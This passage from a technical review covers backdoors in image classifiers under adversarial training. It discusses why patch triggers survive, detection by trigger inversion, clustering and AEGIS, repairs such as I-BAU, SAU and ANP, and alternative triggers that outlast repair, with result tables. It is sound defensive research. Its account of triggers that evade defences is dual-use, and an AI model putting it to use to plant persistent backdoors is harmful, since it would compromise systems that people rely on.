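Trigger shape is the best support for the feature explanation, which explains why patches survive and faint patterns do not. It also explains why spatial training works, since a training attack that moves pixels can break up a patch. The explanation fits warps less well. Gao and colleagues found that L-infinity training easily removed the WaNet warp, although warping can change a pixel near an edge by a large amount. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that a warp changes different pixels in each image and so provides no fixed pattern that stands out.

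Adversarial training can help a clean-label attack more than a dirty-label one. A network can classify clean-label training images with little use of the patch until adversarial training removes its weaker cues. It has to learn a dirty-label patch with or without adversarial training, because only the patch predicts the label. In the ImageNet experiments of Weng and colleagues, a clean-label patch succeeded 3.9% of the time on an ordinary network, while a dirty-label patch succeeded 98.1% of the time, a rate that adversarial training could hardly have raised. The feature explanation therefore predicts a large increase in success only for clean labels, which is where Weng and colleagues found it.

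The excess-capacity theory fits the dirty-label results, in which the faint X failed and patches survived L-infinity training. It was not designed to explain clean-label attacks, and it does not predict success rates from the size of a network. When Weng and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer, the attack success rate on networks without adversarial training fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on ImageNet. With adversarial training, the extra width made little difference. These results do not refute the theory, because networks of both widths probably have spare capacity.

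The effect of ε is the hardest to explain. As ε grows, more natural cues become useless, so a clean-label patch should become more effective. Gao and colleagues did see success rise up to 12/255, but it collapsed at 16/255. At that bound the training attack can close a gap of only 0.13, far less than the contrast of a black-and-white patch. If the patch of Weng and colleagues survived at 16/255 because they had poisoned more of the target class, the feature explanation is missing a variable, the poisoning rate. Seddik and Seddik include the poisoning rate but not adversarial training, and Tao and colleagues include adversarial training but not a trigger on a small share of images. A theory that included all three could predict the ε at which a patch of a given size and frequency stops working.

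## Can robustness tests find a backdoor, and can adversarial perturbations remove it?

A standard robustness test searches only the L-infinity box around each clean image. A patch trigger lies outside that box, so the test misses it, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Weng and colleagues found that measured robustness hardly changed across their trigger variants, although every variant fooled the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on most images.

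A high true robust accuracy rules out a reliable trigger inside the L-infinity box. But an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of about zero with or without a backdoor, so measuring it can't help detect one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the whole training process can plant backdoors that no efficient method detects. The same construction can produce a classifier that looks just like a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power, and the tests below concern simpler backdoors.

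### Adversarial examples on a backdoored model

When Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD at 8/255 on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the backdoor's target class was among the classes the networks predicted least often. With a warping-trigger backdoor, only about 1% of predictions were the target class. PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and for most images that boundary does not lead to the region the backdoor uses.

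PGD attacks aimed at the backdoor's target class succeeded at least 97% of the time on networks with patch, blended and warping triggers. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because targeted attacks usually succeed on ordinary networks too, and the study did not run the same attack on clean networks.

*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial perturbations from triggers by how far they move an image past the decision boundary. An attacker fits an adversarial perturbation to one image and stops just past the boundary. A trigger has to work on every image, so it usually moves images well past the boundary. One detector of adversarial examples makes small random changes to the model and checks whether an image's label flips. The labels of triggered images flip less easily than those of adversarial examples,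 so the detector needs adjusting. Jin and colleagues adapted four adversarial-example detectors and found them more accurate on triggered images than on adversarial examples. These detectors can stop a triggered image when someone submits it, but they don't examine a model before use.

### Trigger inversion

To examine the model itself, a defender can search for one small pattern that sends many different images to the same class. This is trigger inversion. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, looks for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

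Σᵢ L(θ, (1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ + m ⊙ t, c) + λ ‖m‖₁

for a candidate class c. The first term is small when the pattern sends the clean images xᵢ to class c, and the second keeps the mask small. The defender repeats the search for every class and looks for one that needs an unusually small mask. If nine classes need masks of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only nine pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

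PGD gives every image its own perturbation and limits the change to each pixel value. Trigger inversion uses one pattern for all images and limits its area, so it can find a patch whose pixel changes far exceed the L-infinity limit. Searching every class takes time. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and 1,865 seconds on a 43-class traffic sign dataset. Comparing the classes also fails if the attacker targets all of them, because none then stands out.

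### Trigger-like patterns that nobody planted

Models trained on clean data can also contain such patterns, so finding one does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models without planted backdoors, most of them image classifiers, and found 315 trigger-like patterns, with at least one in every model. On one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the validation images to a single class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%, so a test based on size alone could rank the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

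Adversarial training only partly reduced the problem. Tao, Wang and colleagues examined five ImageNet ResNet-50 models trained against L2 perturbations of different sizes. In the models trained with small bounds, they still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest bound, 5.0, the patch had to be bigger than their limit for a valid trigger, but the model's clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary model. Patches probably survive because they change the image so much. A 22 × 22 colour patch that changes each value by 0.4 moves the image an L2 distance of about 15, three times the largest training bound.

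Patterns that alter an image's overall look, rather than a small area, had a success rate of 20% on the model trained at 1.0 and 60% on the one trained at 3.0. None of the five models had been trained against L-infinity perturbations, so the figures may differ for the models on RobustBench.

Tao, Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to the composition of the training data. An attacker can exploit them as effectively as planted triggers, so a user has reason to remove both. Showing that someone poisoned a model requires more evidence, such as a comparison with similar models trained on trusted data.

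### Detecting backdoors in robust models

*Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020), a revised version of *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, proposes a detector called AEGIS for PGD-trained networks. These networks are unusual in that their gradients can turn an image into a recognisable picture of another class. AEGIS uses this to generate pictures of each class and clusters the network's internal features. A clean class should form one cluster, while a poisoned class should form more because the network has learned both the real class and the triggered images that share its label.

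AEGIS identified 11 of 12 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on clean ones, though it wrongly flagged 11.1% of the untargeted classes. The method relies on the assumption that poisoned images differ clearly from the rest of their class. This is reasonable for dirty-label attacks but less so for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images are correctly labeled. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), adds that AEGIS works only on robust models and has difficulty with blended triggers.

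Soremekun and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse fails on robust models, because these models resist the small perturbations, shared across inputs, that the method searches for. This explanation is incomplete, since a small trigger patch that works reliably is such a perturbation. The search may fail to find the patch, or the mask it recovers for the target class may not be small enough to stand out from the masks for other classes.

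### Weng and colleagues' defence tests

Weng and colleagues tested two methods that screen the training data before the final training run. Both first train a network on all the data and record its activations for each image in the target class. Spectral signatures removes the images whose activations deviate most from the average. Activation clustering divides the images into two groups and removes one. The tests favoured the defender, who knew the target class and, for clustering, which group contained more poison.

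The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of removed images that were poisoned. The last row is the rate calculated for random removal from the target class with clean labels.

| Method | Labels and training | 5% poisoned | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Dirty, ordinary | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Clean, adversarial | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
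| Activation clustering | Dirty, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering | Clean, adversarial | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Random removal | Clean | 50% | 10% | 5% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the target class carries the trigger, so a random selection from that class would be about 50% poisoned. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues describe the same 50% as the share of poisoned images that the method caught. By the definition in the main paper, however, both methods did no better than chance on clean-label poison at any of the three rates.

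Enough poison remained after either method that the patch still succeeded more than 97% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, clustering lowered success from 65.4% to 11.9%, but much of that drop probably occurred because the network rarely predicted the target class. Clustering had removed so many clean images of the target class that the network recognised only 8% of that class, down from 38%.

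Trigger unlearning worked much better. The defender recovers a likely trigger with Neural Cleanse, adds it to images of all classes, and trains the model a little further on these images so that the trigger no longer predicts any class.

| Dataset | Trigger | Labels and training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | Dirty, ordinary | 100% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | Clean, adversarial | 99.9% | 0% |
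| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | Dirty, ordinary | 99.7% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | Clean, adversarial | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | Patch | Dirty, ordinary | 98.1% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | Patch | Clean, adversarial | 65.4% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet | Watermark | Dirty, ordinary | 96.3% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | Watermark | Clean, adversarial | 49.7% | 4.0% |

The difference is largest for the watermark, a more complex pattern than the patch. Weng and colleagues show that the pattern recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network partly resembles the real watermark, and they attribute the improvement to adversarial training.

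Their design cannot establish this, because every comparison changes both the labels and the training method. Clean labels alone might explain why screening failed, since the poisoned images really belong to the target class. Clean labels might also produce a weaker link between trigger and class, which would be easier to unlearn. Testing clean labels with ordinary training, and dirty labels with adversarial training, would separate the two causes.

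Soremekun and colleagues' report that Neural Cleanse failed also seems to conflict with these results, but the two tests differ. They used wrongly labelled poison and tested whether Neural Cleanse could identify a backdoored model, whereas Weng and colleagues used correctly labelled poison and measured how well unlearning removed the backdoor.

### I-BAU: unlearning one shared perturbation

Several methods repair a finished model with a small set of clean images and no knowledge of the trigger. Zeng and colleagues adapt the min-max problem of adversarial training by using the same perturbation δ for every image:

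min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

They set C to 10, a very large bound. It allows a 3 × 3 colour patch, which changes 27 values by at most 1 each and so moves the image an L2 distance of at most 5.2. Their method, I-BAU, works as follows.

1. Start with δ at zero and take gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images.
2. Add δ to all the images and compute how their loss depends on the weights.
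3. Add a correction for how δ itself would change if the weights did.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss, and repeat.

The correction is the second term of the gradient:

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

where H is the average loss. Ordinary adversarial training leaves this term out, which is justified when δ is the true maximum. Shared perturbations are harder to optimise, and a simple version without the correction gave very different results over 20 runs. With the correction, I-BAU lowered attack success to below 20% in an average of seven seconds on CIFAR-10.

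### SAU: unlearning errors that two models share

A single perturbation may miss a trigger that changes from image to image, so *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a separate perturbation for each image. Its method, SAU, keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and repairs a second copy.

1. Take five PGD steps on each clean image to find a perturbation that sends both copies to the same wrong class.
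2. Train the second copy to classify the clean images correctly and to give the perturbed images less probability of that wrong class.
3. Repeat with new perturbations.

The method unlearns shared errors because a working trigger causes them. If the trigger still works on the repaired copy, both copies assign the triggered image to the target class. Errors made by only one copy are irrelevant to the backdoor, and unlearning them would reduce accuracy for no benefit.

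SAU limits each pixel change to 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 bound. It removed the WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the largest pixel change caused by the warp averaged 0.172, but failed on small ImageNet pictures, where that average was 0.348. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the bound. The bound cannot fully explain it, because SAU also removed backdoors triggered by white patches, which can change a dark pixel by almost 1.

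### ANP: pruning sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturb the network instead of the image. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, a constant added to its input, by 1 + ξ, choosing the factors to raise the loss on clean images. Under this attack, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of those errors were predictions of the target class, even though no image carried a trigger. Wu and Wang suggest that backdoor neurons are barely active on clean images and that the perturbation activates them.

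Their method, ANP, turns this into a repair.

1. Give each neuron a mask value of 1, which leaves it unchanged.
2. Find a neuron perturbation that raises the loss on the clean images.
3. Adjust the masks so that the network stays accurate both with and without the perturbation.
4. After 2,000 rounds, switch off every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2.

ANP learns values for a ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons rather than its 11 million weights, so it needs little data. It switched off 233 neurons, about 5%, to remove a blended trigger.

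A stronger inner attack can make ANP less effective. When neurons could change by up to 40%, the blended trigger's success rate after pruning was 0.5% with a one-step attack and 31.3% with a ten-step attack. The longer attack made too many neurons look suspicious, so ANP could no longer identify the ones responsible for the backdoor.

### Accuracy and attack success after repair

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from each method's own paper.

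| Method | Clean images | Trigger | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 5,000 | Patch | 84.9% → 83.4% | 98.3% → 12.3% |
| I-BAU | 5,000 | Blended | 84.8% → 82.3% | 99.8% → 13.0% |
| I-BAU | 100 | Watermark | 84.9% → 76.9% | 100.0% → 4.0% |
| SAU | 2,500 | Patch | 91.3% → 89.3% | 95.0% → 1.5% |
| SAU | 2,500 | Blended | 93.5% → 91.0% | 99.9% → 6.1% |
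| ANP | 500 | Patch | 93.7% → 90.2% | 100.0% → 0.5% |
| ANP | 500 | Blended | 94.8% → 93.4% | 100.0% → 0.5% |

Zeng and colleagues treat a success rate near 10% as chance, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU removed the watermark but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The networks and poisoning rates differ between papers, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

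Wei and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions, with 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images. This table shows the remaining attack success.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.9% | 14.0% | 84.9% | 6.1% |
| Different for each image | 98.3% | 0.8% | 63.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
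| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 1.4% | 21.8% | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.3% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Every method removes the patch trigger, so testing a defence only on patches reveals little about how well it works. I-BAU does worst on the trigger that varies between images, as expected for a method that uses a single perturbation. After ANP, the blended trigger still succeeds 84.9% of the time in this comparison but only 0.5% in ANP's original paper, even though that paper used a fifth as many clean images. ANP's settings may need tuning for each model, which is difficult for a defender who does not know the trigger. SAU is the most consistent, but the researchers who proposed it also ran the comparison.

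A model can still misclassify triggered images when the attack's success rate is low. After SAU, the blended trigger produced its target class only 6.1% of the time, but the model classified 64.9% of the triggered images correctly. SAU's training allows this because it rewards the repaired copy for predicting a different class from the frozen one, even if that class is also wrong.

All these repairs started from ordinary networks, and the tables list clean accuracy and attack success, not robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The results therefore don't show whether a robust model would stay robust after such a repair. A defender who still has the training data can aim for both robustness and backdoor removal from the start. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) filter out suspicious images and then adversarially train on the rest. They report that this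 removes backdoors about as well as more complex methods and also produces a robust model.

### Alternative triggers

Defenders usually judge a repair by testing whether the original trigger still works. In 2026, Abad and colleagues showed that this test can be misleading. They compared a network's internal signals on clean and triggered images to estimate the direction in which the trigger shifts those signals. They then searched for other image changes that cause a similar shift and make the network predict the target class.

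On repaired CIFAR-10 networks, these alternatives worked far more often than the original triggers. BAN, which trains the model further while perturbing its neurons, cut the original triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, but the alternatives succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which trains the model to imitate the internal signals of a clean one, the originals succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%. Alternatives often still worked even when the defender knew the exact trigger and trained the model to ignore it.

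Abad and colleagues conclude that a repair should remove the internal direction that the backdoor uses, not just one pattern that activates it. A separate test suggests that this direction matters, because shifting the internal signals of clean images along it, without changing any pixels, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

Whether the alternatives show a surviving backdoor is less clear. Each one is fitted to a single image, like an adversarial example, whereas a patch or blended trigger works on many. The networks were not adversarially trained, so a targeted attack could probably have reached the attacker's chosen class even without a backdoor. Running the same search on clean networks, and towards classes the attacker did not choose, would show how much of its success is due to the backdoor. The test would be sharper on adversarially trained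 networks, which have fewer ordinary adversarial examples for the search to find.
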